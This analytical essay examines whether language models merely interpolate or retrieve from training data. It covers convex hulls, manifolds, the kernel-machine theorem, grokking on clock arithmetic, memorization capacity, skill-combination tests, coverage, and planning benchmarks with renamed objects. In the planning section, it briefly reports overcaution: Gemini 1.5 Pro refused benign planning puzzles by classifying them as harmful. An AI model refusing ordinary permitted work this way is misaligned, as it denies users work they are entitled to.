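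On this definition, nearly everything a modern network does is extrapolation, so the claim that models only interpolate is false. But this is little evidence that models reason, because the images a network classifies correctly and the ones it gets wrong both lie outside the hull. Balestriero and colleagues also conclude that this definition doesn't track how well models generalize, and they hope for a geometrical definition that does.

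The definition is even less useful for text. Suppose each possible word in each position is a separate coordinate, set to 1 if the word is there and 0 if it isn't. Every sentence is a corner of a cube, so no average of other sentences can equal it. A sentence that differs from a stored one by a single comma would count as extrapolation.

### Interpolation on a curved surface

Skeptics can reasonably reply that real images occupy only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, since most combinations look like static. If a photographer takes a series of pictures of a face as it turns from left to right, each picture has millions of pixels, but a single number, the angle of the face, describes how they differ. The manifold hypothesis holds that many kinds of natural data similarly lie near manifolds, which are curved surfaces with far fewer dimensions than the space around them.

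The AI researcher François Chollet builds on this idea in the 2025 edition of his textbook *Deep Learning with Python*, arguing that deep networks generalize through "interpolation on a manifold". In his account, they can handle new camera angles or lighting if the training data amply cover such changes, but fail on kinds of variation the data did not cover. He describes a language model as an "interpolative database" of facts and small programs, in which the prompt specifies a location.

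Balestriero and colleagues anticipated part of this. If the training points lie on a circle, their hull is a polygon with its corners on the circle, so every other point on the circle is outside the hull, however many training points there are. They also simulated data on a single curve that wound through many dimensions, and the number of training points needed for new points to fall inside the hull still grew exponentially with the number of dimensions. But Chollet can measure distance along the curve, where a new point on the circle lies between its neighbors. Freeborn thinks that both accounts are "probably right", since most predictions extrapolate from the hull but are close to interpolation on the manifold. If so, the two sides disagree about the meaning of "interpolation" rather than about what the models do.

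In *Interpolation, extrapolation, and local generalization in common neural networks*, Bonnasse-Gahot (2022) looked for the curved surface directly. He trained small networks to recognize handwritten digits and to sort photographs into ten categories. Just before giving its answer, each network represents an image with 128 numbers. He trained a second network to compress these to 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers and then reconstruct the original 128. If the first network could classify images just as well from the reconstructions, the smaller set must have kept almost all the information needed for classification. Eight numbers were enough, and sometimes four. In that smaller space, the vast majority of test images lay inside the hull of the training images. Better networks also needed fewer numbers.

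Bonnasse-Gahot found that the hull was still a poor guide to whether the network would classify an image correctly. With each image reduced to sixteen numbers, about half the test images fell inside the hull, so he could compare them with the rest. Distance to the nearest training image predicted correct classification much more reliably. The network was prone to misclassify images that were inside the hull but far from any training image, while images just outside the hull but close to a training image were usually classified correctly. He considers this dependence on nearby training images typical of interpolation.

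Bonnasse-Gahot's finding about distance is a real prediction, because it could have been wrong. It partly failed for the simpler networks on photographs, where some measures of distance did not show the pattern. He replies that this fits his main point, since those networks perform poorly. He may be right, but the prediction is weaker if both the pattern and its absence count as support for it.

A more serious problem is that he identified the small space "a posteriori", after the network had learned its task. By the last layer, a trained network has grouped images by category. A test image lands near the training images of its category largely because the network has recognized it. Its closeness to them therefore partly results from the success it is meant to explain.

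The method could still be useful for prediction. Someone could take a trained network, fix the space and the distance using only the training images, and then predict which new images the network will get wrong. Bonnasse-Gahot built his space from the training images, so it meets this condition, but one of his distances doesn't, because measuring how far an image is from the nearest training image of the correct category requires knowing that category. And since the space comes from a trained network, nobody can use it to predict what a network will be able to do before its developers train it.

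Claims about language models are usually much less specific. A critic who says that a model only interpolates on a manifold, but doesn't describe the manifold before the test, can extend it to include each new success, much as a defender of Kambhampati could broaden the meaning of "retrieval". Some smooth manifold always passes through the training examples and any finite number of successes, so the claim that one exists doesn't rule out any test result.

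Failures don't refute this sort of claim either. In his blog post *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (2023), Chollet writes that interpolation can lead to both generalization and hallucinations (confident false statements). This may well be true, but if a model interpolates both when it is right and when it is wrong, knowing that it interpolates doesn't help predict which it will be.

### Who decides what is similar

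Millière and Buckner say that a model interpolates when an input or task is well supported by the training data, meaning that it is sufficiently similar to training examples under "an appropriate notion of similarity". The model extrapolates when there is little or no such support. This definition doesn't mention hulls or surfaces, is close to how researchers talk, and applies to text as easily as to images. But it doesn't specify who decides which notion of similarity is appropriate, or when.

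One of Chollet's examples shows how much the definition of similarity matters. For a few months after its release, ChatGPT would answer that ten kilos of steel weigh the same as one kilo of feathers. The web contains many copies of a trick question that compares one kilo of each, where "the same" is the right answer. If questions are similar when they share most of their words, the trick question is the new question's nearest neighbor, and a model that copies its answer will make this mistake. If questions are similar when they compare the same quantities, the nearest neighbors are questions about whether ten is more than one, and the model should get it right. A critic who picks the definition after seeing the model's answer can explain either result, but couldn't have predicted it.

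Chollet does make predictions that could turn out to be wrong. He writes that developers fix such prompts one at a time, and that even the fixed prompts will fail after small changes. He doesn't say which changes, which makes the prediction harder to check, but a model that reliably compared lead with popcorn, in any amounts, would count against him. He also claims that a language model's success has "nothing to do with problem complexity, and everything to do with familiarity". This implies that models will solve hard but familiar problems and fail easy but unfamiliar ones. To test this, someone would have to measure familiarity without looking at the model's score, because the claim is circular if the only evidence that a problem was familiar is that the model solved it.

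Researchers who control the training data can specify what counts as similar to it before they test a model. Millière and Buckner cite an experiment on subject-verb agreement in which models trained only on text where the subject stood next to its verb, as in "The keys are here". The models still chose the right verb when many words came between the two, as in "The keys to the cabinet are here". This result would have refuted a skeptic who had claimed that models can handle only the distances they have seen. A skeptic who now says that the sentences were similar after all, because both involve agreement, has changed the measure of similarity after seeing the result.

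### Every trained network as a sum over its examples

One can also let the model determine what is similar. Pedro Domingos did this in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine* (2020), and his theorem at first seems to prove the deflationary view.

A kernel machine comes close to literal retrieval. It stores its training examples and compares each new input x with all of them:

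f(x) = a₁K(x, x₁) + … + a_N K(x, x_N) + b.

Here the kernel K measures how similar two inputs are, the weight aᵢ sets how much example xᵢ counts, and b is a constant. Domingos showed that any model trained by gradient descent has approximately this form. Gradient descent is the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters, in many small steps that each reduce the error.

The proof follows the model's answer to x through training. Whenever training adjusts the weights to improve the answer to example xᵢ, the answer to x changes too, because it depends on the same weights. For a model whose output is a single number, the size of this side effect depends on

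K_t(x, xᵢ) = ∇f(x) · ∇f(xᵢ),

where ∇f(x) lists how much the output for x would change if each weight changed slightly. If x and xᵢ rely on the same weights in the same way, K_t is large. At each moment t, the output for x changes at the rate −Σᵢ Lᵢ′K_t(x, xᵢ), where Lᵢ′ is how fast the error on example i grows as the model's output for it increases. Adding up these changes over the whole of training gives

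f(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x)K(x, xᵢ) + b(x).

In this formula, K is the total of K_t over training, aᵢ(x) is the average of −Lᵢ′ weighted by K_t, and b(x) is the untrained model's answer. The formula is exact for infinitely small training steps and approximate for ordinary ones. Domingos concluded that deep networks in effect memorize their training examples and predict by comparing new inputs with them.

But similarity here can change as the network learns, whereas in an ordinary kernel machine it is fixed before training. The linear model f(x) = w · x, which multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, behaves like an ordinary kernel machine. Its ∇f(x) is just x, so K_t(x, xᵢ) = x · xᵢ throughout training, and aᵢ doesn't depend on x. In a deep network, ∇f(x) depends on the current weights, so two inputs may start out unrelated and end up almost identical by this measure because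 the network has learned features they share. The weights aᵢ(x) also depend on the query, as Domingos noted, so the same example can strongly affect one answer and barely affect another.

The theorem also applies both to a network that has learned a rule and to one that has memorized random labels. It holds whether the model passes or fails its next test, so it can't be evidence that a model will fail. A trained network doesn't use its training examples when it answers, and developers could delete them without changing its output. The sum describes how training produced the answer, so it is another explanation based on a model's origin. The sum could still help trace which examples influenced a particular answer.

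### A network that adds on a clock

A small network shows how the same behavior can fit both descriptions. In *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This works like adding hours on a clock numbered 0 to 112, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers. Each number was a separate token, so nothing in the input indicated that 57 comes after 56.

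At first the network learned the training pairs by heart and did badly on the others. After much more training, it began to get nearly all the other pairs right too, a delayed improvement that researchers call grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how it did this. The network had learned to represent each number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), which give its position on a circle. Here w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k, so each step from one number to the next is k/113 of a full turn. It combined the two positions using identities from school trigonometry:

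cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a+b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

The network then scored each possible answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), which is highest when c is correct. With one value of k, some wrong answers score almost as well. The network added the scores for five values of k, and only the correct answer scored high on all five. Removing these five components from the network's output damaged its performance, while removing the others did not.

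Whether this counts as interpolation depends on how the pairs are represented. If each token has its own coordinate, every new pair lies outside the hull of the training pairs, so the network extrapolates. If the pairs are points on a grid, with a along one side and b along the other, training pairs surround nearly all the new ones, so it interpolates. But the network never received the grid, and averaging neighbors on it would still give wrong answers in places. For example, the pair 56 and 56 gives 112, while 56 and 57 gives 0, and the average of the two answers is 56.

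The circles the network learned offer the best case for retrieval. They put a new pair at exactly the same final position as every training pair with the same sum (about 34 of them), so a deflationist can say that the network simply returns the answer those pairs share. But the network has to add to find those pairs, and someone else would call that addition computing the answer.

Grokking also shows a limit of any definition based only on inputs. The training pairs and the new pairs stayed the same while the network went from failing on the new pairs to succeeding, so such a definition must classify the new pairs the same way before and after the improvement. The change was in the network's internal processing. Freeborn suggests looking at compression instead, because a system that memorizes needs a longer description as the data grow, while one that has found a regularity does not. The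 trigonometric method covers the remaining pairs without any addition, whereas a table of answers would need thousands more entries.

Chollet uses ordinary addition as an example of what networks cannot learn exactly. He writes that a transformer trained on sums written in digits guesses by interpolating between the examples it has seen, because smooth geometric transformations are poorly suited to step-by-step procedures such as carrying. Nanda and colleagues' network consists of such transformations, yet it learned a general method for clock arithmetic. Chollet could fairly answer that clock arithmetic is an easy case. It has a natural geometric form and involves no carrying, and the network can't add a number for which it has no token. The experiment also doesn't show that large language models add this way.

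A deflationist could have predicted that this network would answer each new pair from training pairs that share a number with it. Of those, only the reversed pair has the same sum, and it is in the training set about 30% of the time. The network would then get roughly 30% of the new pairs right, apart from lucky guesses. It actually got nearly all of them right, so the prediction would have failed.

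The claim that language models interpolate is testable only if the skeptic chooses the space and the distance measure before the test, and says how far from the training examples the model will start to fail. Otherwise the skeptic can always choose a space where new inputs lie close to old ones, so the geometry of high-dimensional data doesn't refute deflationary accounts in general. One attempt to set such a boundary in advance is coverage, the set of inputs that can be reached from training examples by swapping interchangeable fragments.

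## Defining retrieval so that it rules something out

### Stored text

On the narrowest definition, retrieval means reproducing text stored in the model's weights. A model that only retrieves in this sense can't reproduce more text than its weights can store, and it can't give a correct answer that appears nowhere in its training text, except by luck.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured how much information models can memorize. They trained small models built like GPT-2, with 100,000 to 20 million parameters, on sequences of 64 tokens picked at random from a vocabulary of 2,048. Each random token carries 11 bits of information, so each sequence carries 704. General knowledge doesn't help predict a random sequence, so a model that gives one a probability far above chance must have memorized at least part of it. For example, if a trained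 model gives a sequence a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, it has memorized 604 of the 704 bits.

Morris and colleagues then used larger and larger training sets until the total memorized stopped rising. A model with 6.86 million parameters leveled off at about 25 million bits, enough for about 36,000 complete sequences. Across the GPT family, they estimate a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each parameter with 32 bits instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83.

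One recent model has 8 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens of text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could hold about 29 billion bits, or one bit for every 520 tokens. Arora and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, quote a formula for how prediction error falls as models and training sets grow. It implies that even an ideal predictor would still need about 2.3 bits per token to record which words actually came next. Even compressed that well, the whole corpus would take up about 35 trillion bits, and the model has room for less than 0.1% of it.

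The figure of 3.6 bits depends on the setup. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.78 bits per parameter for models that memorized random labels. Morris and colleagues cite an earlier estimate of about 2 bits, based on stored facts. These figures measure what models actually stored, so a better training method might store more. But the conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, because the 8-billion-parameter model takes up about 32 gigabytes on disk. Even if every bit of that file held compressed training text, it would hold less than 1% of the corpus.

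A skeptic can reply that a model doesn't need to store everything. At 3.6 bits per parameter, this one could still hold about 12 billion tokens, roughly 100,000 books, if it used its weights for nothing else. The capacity limit refutes the claim that a model stores its whole corpus, but not the claim that it stores the passages people ask about most.

Morris and colleagues also trained models on real web text, after removing duplicates. They gave each model the first half of a 64-token passage and checked whether it produced the second half. Models with very small training sets completed every training passage. This rate fell as the training sets grew, until it almost exactly matched the rate for unseen passages, so the completions that remained were no evidence of memory. The models began to improve on unseen text only once the training data exceeded their capacity. One theory is that a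 model without room to store each passage separately has to rely on what the passages have in common.

To separate memory from generalization in real text, Morris and colleagues define the unintended memorization of a passage x as

H(x | θ) − H(x | θ, θ̂),

where H is the length in bits of the shortest description of x, θ̂ is the trained model and θ is a reference model that stands for general knowledge of the language. The formula gives the number of bits that the trained model saves someone who already has the reference model. This makes memorization measurable, but the result depends on the choice of reference. For real text, they used a model trained on much more data, including everything the first model had seen. Both models would probably know the opening of a national anthem by heart, so the formula would count it as generalization, while most people would call it memory.

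### A compressed table of counts

Kambhampati's 2024 tutorial *On the role of Large Language Models in Planning* starts from a table instead of stored passages. For every possible run of 3,000 words, the table would list how often each word came next in the training text. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, it would have 50,000³⁰⁰⁰ rows, or about 10¹⁴⁰⁹⁷. Nearly all of them would be empty, so a literal table would have no entry for most new prompts. The Markov chain version of the parrot claim fails for the same reason.

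Kambhampati agrees that no model could contain this table. In his account, a model approximates the table with a much smaller function, which also gives useful probabilities for empty rows. He writes that the function learns to "abstract" and "cluster" over "similar" sequences.

Allowing the table to be compressed gives up almost everything the original table ruled out. Suppose the training text contains a million different sums. A model could compress them by keeping the common ones and guessing the rest from sums that look alike. It could also learn the rule for addition, which takes up much less space and gives correct answers to sums that weren't in the text. Both count as compressed tables. So would a program that worked out the consequences of every possible move before writing a plan, as long as it output a probability for each possible next word. A test that distinguishes rote learning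 from reasoning therefore can't count against the claim that a model is a compressed table.

Kambhampati's *Can LLMs Reason & Plan?* (2024), the slides for a talk, describes an experiment that shows the difficulty. Given a worked example of how to stack three blocks in alphabetical order, a model correctly stacked towers of 4 to 15 blocks in all 12 tests. Kambhampati finds this unsurprising because language models are "great at mimicking patterns". He may be right, and the same slides show that models did badly when the advice in the prompt was more general. But a model that extends a three-block example to fifteen blocks is following a procedure, if a very simple one, and the phrase "mimicking patterns" leaves open how complicated a procedure would have to be before it counted as something else.

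In the same talk, he says a model's completions come from "the same distribution" as its training text. That claim would rule something out if he gave a way to check whether a particular answer belongs to the distribution. A distribution that gives every sentence some probability, however small, doesn't exclude any answer.

Kambhampati also claims that a problem's computational complexity has no bearing on a model's ability to guess the answer. If the claim is about speed, a standard model does do about the same amount of work for each token, although a reasoning model can write many more tokens before it answers a hard question. If the claim is about accuracy, it amounts to Chollet's claim that only familiarity matters. A steady fall in accuracy as equally familiar problems took more steps would refute it.

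One of his examples comes closer to a definition that rules something out. In a type of logic puzzle called 3-SAT, the solver sets each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list is met. Random puzzles nearly always have a solution when there are few conditions per variable and almost never when there are many, with a sudden change in between. A network trained on random puzzles might learn to judge them by the ratio of conditions to variables without learning to solve any. This hypothesis specifies the pattern the network uses, so it predicts particular mistakes. If a puzzle has few conditions per variable but contains a hidden contradiction, the network should wrongly call it solvable.

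### Recombination of known skills

A wider definition of retrieval includes combining what a model has learned in new ways. Arora and Goyal argue by counting that such combinations must go well beyond the training text. Suppose there are 10,000 basic language skills, such as working out what a pronoun refers to. They form about 4 × 10¹⁴ sets of four. A passage that uses ten skills contains 210 of these sets, so a corpus of 50 billion such passages would contain at most about 10¹³. At least 97% of the sets would never appear. A model that could handle even 10% of all the sets would have to handle many that were not in its training text.

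Arora and Goyal also argue that models should become competent at combinations of skills almost as quickly as at single skills. Suppose a model misunderstands 5% of passages. If we join the passages in pairs, at most 10% of the pairs contain one it misunderstands. The model is therefore at least as competent at pairs of skills as a model that misunderstands 10% of single passages is at single skills. In their framework, a tenfold increase in scale roughly halves the error rate, which doubles the number of skills a model can combine at a given level of competence.

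This depends on several assumptions, including that each passage draws on a random set of skills and that multiple-choice questions can reveal a model's misunderstandings. The two skills in a pair may also come from separate passages, so the argument doesn't show that a model can do the harder task of using both in one sentence.

Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested the harder kind in *Skill-Mix*. They listed 101 skills, such as metaphor and red herring, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing and dueling. Their test picks k skills and one topic at random, and the model must write a sensible passage on that topic that shows all k skills in at most k − 1 sentences. For k = 4, Yu and colleagues took more than seven minutes on average to write such a passage themselves. They call a model "beyond stochastic parrots" if it can correctly use combinations of skills and topic that were not in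 its training corpus.

Simply counting the combinations doesn't settle whether a model has done this. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, or 7.9 billion with the topics, and a large corpus has more sentences than that. Yu and colleagues therefore estimated how often the skills and topics occur. They dropped the 17 most common skills and estimated that a remaining skill appears at most 1.44% of the time on average and a topic at most 0.22%, in a corpus of at most 50 billion sentences. If skills occur independently, the share of five-skill combinations that the corpus could contain is at most

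0.0144⁵ × 0.0022 × 50,000,000,000 ≈ 0.07.

GPT-4 succeeded on about 12% of these combinations, so new combinations must account for at least five of those twelve percentage points. No other model tested scored above zero at five skills under these conditions.

The limit rises with the size of the corpus. Zhao, Kaur and colleagues (2024), in *Can Models Learn Skill Composition from Examples?*, put it at 11% for a corpus of 2 trillion tokens, and note that GPT-4 may have trained on more. The table extends the same arithmetic to six skills and to 15 trillion tokens.

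| Skills combined | Limit for 50 billion sentences | Limit for 2 trillion tokens | Limit for 15 trillion tokens | GPT-4's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7% | 11% | 83% | 12% |
| 6 | 0.1% | 0.2% | 1.2% | 8% |

The result for five skills is weak evidence. Yu and colleagues tested at most 100 combinations for each k, so chance could account for much of the gap between 7% and 12%, and a corpus of 15 trillion tokens could contain most of the combinations. The result for six skills is much stronger, because even the largest corpus in the table could account for only a small part of GPT-4's success. But it assumes that skills occur independently, which Yu and colleagues checked only for pairs. If some skills tend to appear together, as they might in persuasive speeches, the corpus could contain more of the combinations than estimated. GPT-4 also graded its own answers, although Yu and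 colleagues spot-checked the grades.

These results count against the stored-text definition, which rules out correct passages that combine skills in ways the corpus never did. They are compatible with recombination, which predicts that GPT-4 would succeed, because every skill on the list has a Wikipedia entry and GPT-4's training data surely covered them all.

Zhao and colleagues showed that models can get better at combining skills in general. They fine-tuned two small models on 13,957 passages written by GPT-4, each using one to three skills. The passages with two or three skills used only literary and rhetorical ones. They then tested the models on combinations of other skills, such as logic and common sense, which had appeared in fine-tuning only one at a time. On combinations of three, one model's success rate rose from 4% to 37% and the other's from 8% to 49%. The second model's rate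 also rose from 1% to 26% on combinations of four, more skills than any fine-tuning passage used. Training on single skills alone helped much less, so most of the improvement came from learning to combine skills.

This would refute a recombination account on which a model has to learn each combination separately. It wouldn't refute an account on which a model can combine only as many skills as it has seen together, because the models' original training text surely contained passages with four or five skills. A recombination account needs some such limit to rule anything out. It also needs a fixed list of pieces, so that a defender can't keep dividing them into smaller ones.

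### How coverage works

*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) defines pattern matching as generalizing by swapping fragments that behave alike in the training data. The training data therefore determine both which fragments can be swapped and how far pattern matching can generalize.

Their definition applies to tasks with inputs of a fixed length and one correct output for each. Let f be the function that gives the correct output, and let D be the set of inputs in the training data. Two fragments a and a′, which fill the same positions in an input, are functionally k-equivalent if they meet two conditions:

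1. D contains at least k pairs of inputs that are identical except that one has a where the other has a′.
2. In every such pair, f gives both inputs the same output.

The substitution graph has a point for every possible input, and a line joins two inputs if swapping equivalent fragments turns one into the other. The k-coverage of D consists of every input that is in D or connected to it by a path of these lines. The number k is the minimum number of contexts two fragments must share to be treated as equivalent, so a higher k requires stronger evidence.

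Suppose the only tokens are A, B and C, and each input has three of them. A learner has seen the outputs for five of the 27 possible inputs:

| First two tokens | Output if A comes third | Output if B comes third | Output if C comes third |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB | B | C | A |
| CA | B | C | not seen |

The fragments AB and CA give the same output as each other when followed by A and when followed by B, so they are functionally 2-equivalent. Swapping AB for CA turns ABC, which the learner has seen, into CAC, which it hasn't. CAC is therefore in the 2-coverage, and the learner should answer A. It isn't in the 3-coverage, because the fragments share only two contexts. If CAB had given A instead of C, the fragments would not be equivalent, and CAC would be outside the coverage. The remaining 21 inputs, such as BBC, are outside the coverage for every k, because no permitted swap leads to them.

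Coverage is narrower than the usual idea that a model should handle new combinations of familiar parts, because a learner may have seen every part of an input without having evidence that any of the parts are interchangeable.

### Experiments on coverage

Chang and colleagues' main experiment uses the same kind of task with a vocabulary of 50 tokens instead of three. One table turns the first two tokens of the input into a hidden intermediate token, and a second table turns that token and the third input token into the output. They call this a two-hop task. They filled both tables at random, so a model couldn't use shortcuts such as 3 + 5 = 5 + 3. They then trained GPT-2 models from scratch on 10,000 of the 125,000 possible inputs.

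For each new input, they calculated the highest k for which it was still covered. Accuracy rose strongly with k. The model learned well-supported inputs quickly but improved slowly on weakly supported ones, even after very long training. On inputs that required a table entry it had never seen, its accuracy stayed at chance, about 2%. In principle, 5,000 examples were enough to put every test input built from familiar parts in the 1-coverage, but the model needed stronger evidence.

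The model developed similar representations for fragments with the same intermediate token, and the similarity was greater where the evidence was stronger. Further tests indicated that the model used these clusters to produce its answers.

Chang and colleagues also worked out how much data a learner limited to k-coverage needs to master every new combination of familiar parts in the two-hop task. For n tokens, the number of examples N has to grow roughly as

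N ≈ n^(2.5 − 0.5/k).

A rough calculation shows where the exponent comes from. There are n² possible two-token fragments, and about n of them lead to each intermediate token. Each fragment appears in training with about m = N/n² different third tokens, so two fragments share about m²/n third tokens. When this number is small, the chance that they share at least k is roughly (m²/n)^k. Each fragment needs about one partner among the n that lead to the same intermediate token, so n(m²/n)^k must be at least about 1. Solving for N gives the formula.

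The exponent is 2 for k = 1 and approaches 2.5 as k grows. The measured value was 2.26, so doubling the number of tokens requires almost five times as much data. It stayed about the same as the models grew from 68 million to 1.5 billion parameters, and the exponent for Mamba, a model with a different design, was also within the predicted range. So larger models didn't need noticeably fewer examples as the task grew, which is a surprising and fairly specific result. But the theory doesn't specify k in advance, so any exponent from 2 to 2.5 would have agreed with it. For a task with three steps, the measured exponent was 2.58, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

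The definition also predicts trouble when one token affects the output in two ways. In another task, the second token helps determine the intermediate token and also affects the final step directly. AB and CA may lead to the same intermediate token but give different outputs because their second tokens differ, so a learner can safely swap only fragments with the same second token. With 50 tokens, a fragment has about 50 possible partners in the two-hop task but only about one in this one.

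Chang and colleagues call this path ambiguity. As predicted, the models failed to master the task, even when the training set contained 50,000 of the roughly 61,000 combinations of familiar parts. Increasing the model size to 1.5 billion parameters didn't help much. One model reached 96% accuracy on new combinations after 36,000 passes through the data, but it still represented the same intermediate token differently depending on the second token.

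Training models to write down the intermediate token before the answer partly helped. It reduced the exponent for the three-step task from 2.58 to 1.76, because the model could learn each step separately. On the task with path ambiguity, accuracy improved but stayed below the level reached on the two-hop task under the same conditions. Writing the step gives a model the intermediate token, but the model still has little evidence about which fragments it can swap in the final step.

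### What coverage rules out

Chang and colleagues say they provide a "predictive, falsifiable boundary" for pattern matching. Anyone with the training data can calculate the coverage before testing a model. If the model then reliably succeeded outside the coverage, that would refute the claim that it only matches patterns in their sense. A defender of the claim could not reply that the new inputs were similar to the training data, because the definition already determines which inputs count as similar.

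Because the tables were random, even a brilliant mathematician could not have worked out a missing entry from the others and would have scored about 2%. The models' chance-level scores outside the coverage are therefore not evidence that they only match patterns. The informative results are the ones that could have turned out differently, such as the rise in accuracy with k and the trouble with path ambiguity.

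A fairer test needs a task with a rule to discover, such as the clock addition done by the network that Nanda and colleagues studied. Two different numbers never give the same result when added to the same third number, so the training data support no swap of one number for another that leads to a new pair. The coverage is therefore just the 30% of pairs used in training. The network got nearly all the other pairs right, so by Chang and colleagues' definition it was not just matching patterns. Their definition therefore rules out behavior that researchers have observed in at least one small transformer.

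Chang and colleagues expect successes like this, and describe two other kinds of generalization that could explain them. A model may use a general property of an operation, such as the fact that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition. It may also learn an operation in one position and reuse it in another. A deflationist could call both pattern matching too, but would then need something other than coverage to mark the limit of pattern matching.

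Coverage's main weakness is that it is hard to apply to deployed models. It is defined for inputs of a fixed length with one correct output, but a chatbot's prompts vary in length and often have many good answers. Two fragments count as equivalent only if they appear in otherwise identical inputs, and long passages of ordinary text are rarely identical except for one fragment. Calculating coverage also requires the full training data, which developers often keep secret.

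Chang and colleagues suggest that coverage may explain several known failures of large models. One is the "reversal curse", in which a model trained on the statement that B is A's parent fails to infer that A is B's child. They argue that a pattern-matching model can't reverse a relation unless its training data show that the two forms are equivalent. This is plausible, but they didn't calculate the coverage of any large model's training data, so it explains known failures without predicting new ones. To turn it into a prediction, someone would have to work out which relations the data support in both directions and then test whether the model fails on the others.

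## Testing a model whose training data cannot be seen

Outsiders who cannot see a chatbot's training text can still test it by altering a task that surely appears many times in that text, so that memorized answers are wrong. A model that only recalls answers should fail the altered task, while one that has learned a general procedure should do about as well as before.

### How to alter a task

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked GPT-4 to multiply 328 by 9/5 and add 32, which is the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It correctly answered 622.4. When they asked it to multiply 328 by 7/5 and add 31, it answered 457.6 instead of 490.2. The arithmetic is equally hard, but the temperature formula appears on many web pages and the other formula has no special use.

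This alteration changes the rule, but researchers can also keep the rule and rename the things it applies to, as Kambhampati's group did with planning problems. They can also choose cases where the right answer is unlikely text, such as a coded message that decodes to a scrambled sentence, or cases that are themselves rare, such as chess positions that hardly ever arise in a game.

Renaming should make a model fail if it retrieves answers by matching words, but not if it retrieves them by matching the structure of a familiar puzzle. Changing the rule should make it fail in both cases. The right test therefore depends on which kind of retrieval the deflationist has in mind.

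A low score on the altered task is informative only if the altered and original tasks are equally hard for someone using the general procedure. Conventional planning programs still work after renaming, but people may do worse without familiar names, so testing people too is useful.

The model must also be able to process the altered task. Ciphers that shift letters would be an unfair test of a model that reads text in tokens and can't spell them. McCoy and colleagues therefore asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to spell 1,000 words that are single tokens, and both got more than 99% right.

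Finally, once researchers publish an altered task, it can enter the training data of later models. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) describes a set of planning problems with two precautions against this. Random strings replace the names of objects in well-known puzzles, and two of the five types of problem are new. The new types are probably the stronger precaution, because the replacement names can still hint at the originals. In the paper's example, "airplane_1" becomes "air_4f77ec".

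### Renamed planning problems

The longest-running test of this kind uses PlanBench, a collection of planning problems that Kambhampati's group developed in 2022. Its main set contains 600 problems from Blocksworld, a puzzle about rearranging stacks of blocks. Each problem has 3 to 5 blocks and takes 2 to 16 moves. Another version uses the same 600 problems but replaces the names of the moves and the relations between blocks with misleading words.

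*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports that GPT-4, with one worked example in the prompt, solved 206 of the plain problems and 26 of the renamed ones. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had the best score on the plain problems among ordinary language models, at 62.6%, but solved 0.8% of the renamed ones, or 3.5% with a worked example. No ordinary model tested reached 5% on the renamed problems.

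These scores are close to the collapse that the approximate-retrieval thesis predicted. But the models might have failed only because they couldn't interpret the new names, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave no answers because it classified the renamed problems as harmful. Valmeekam and colleagues tested the first possibility by telling GPT-4 what each new name stood for. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine steps of reasoning should have translated the problem, solved it and recovered most of the lost accuracy. GPT-4's accuracy was only 10%, compared with about 35% on the plain problems.

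In September 2024 OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the renamed ones. Because the misleading names had been public for about two years, Valmeekam and colleagues made a new version with random strings, and o1-preview solved 37.3%. They also switched to a formal notation for this version, so the lower score doesn't prove that the earlier names were in o1's training data. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar drop for o1-preview, from 94% to 52%, in Logistics, a type of problem about delivering packages by truck and plane.

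The group had described ordinary language models as approximate retrievers, but it called o1 an "approximate reasoner" and placed it in a new class, Large Reasoning Models. The retrieval thesis, as the group states it, therefore makes no prediction about o1.

In November 2025, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp published a harder test in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. They took eight types of problem from a 2023 planning competition and generated 45 new problems of each type, some with hundreds of blocks. In the renamed version, they replaced every name with a random string. Software checked each plan move by move. For comparison, they ran LAMA, a conventional planning program, for up to 30 minutes per problem.

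LAMA solved 204 of the 360 problems with either set of names. GPT-5 solved 205 plain problems and 152 renamed ones, Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 155 and 146, and DeepSeek R1 solved 157 and 93. Gemini wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed problems, which suggests that they were harder for it. But its total fell by only nine, and on Blocksworld it solved more renamed problems (28) than plain ones (21). Each model had one attempt per problem, so a difference that small may be chance.

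In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents*, La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on PlanBench. Without planning software, Gemini 3 Flash solved 97.0% of the renamed Blocksworld problems and GPT-5.4 solved 33.3%. In Logistics, Gemini 3 Flash did equally well under both sets of names, while GPT-5.4 fell from 49.3% to 7.3%. The older and smaller GPT-5-mini averaged 76.6% across the four problem types tested, compared with about 28% for GPT-5.4, so GPT-5.4 may have been answering with little or no step-by-step reasoning. These figures come from three runs of 50 problems, and another language model judged whether each plan matched the reference answer.

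*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, October 2026) tested Qwen 2.5-72B, an older model, on the same 40 Blocksworld problems with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the names replaced by meaningless tokens. The model solved 67.5%, 62.5%, 47.5%, 37.5% and 40.0% of them, respectively. With only 40 problems, the differences between neighboring scores mean little, but the overall fall is probably real.

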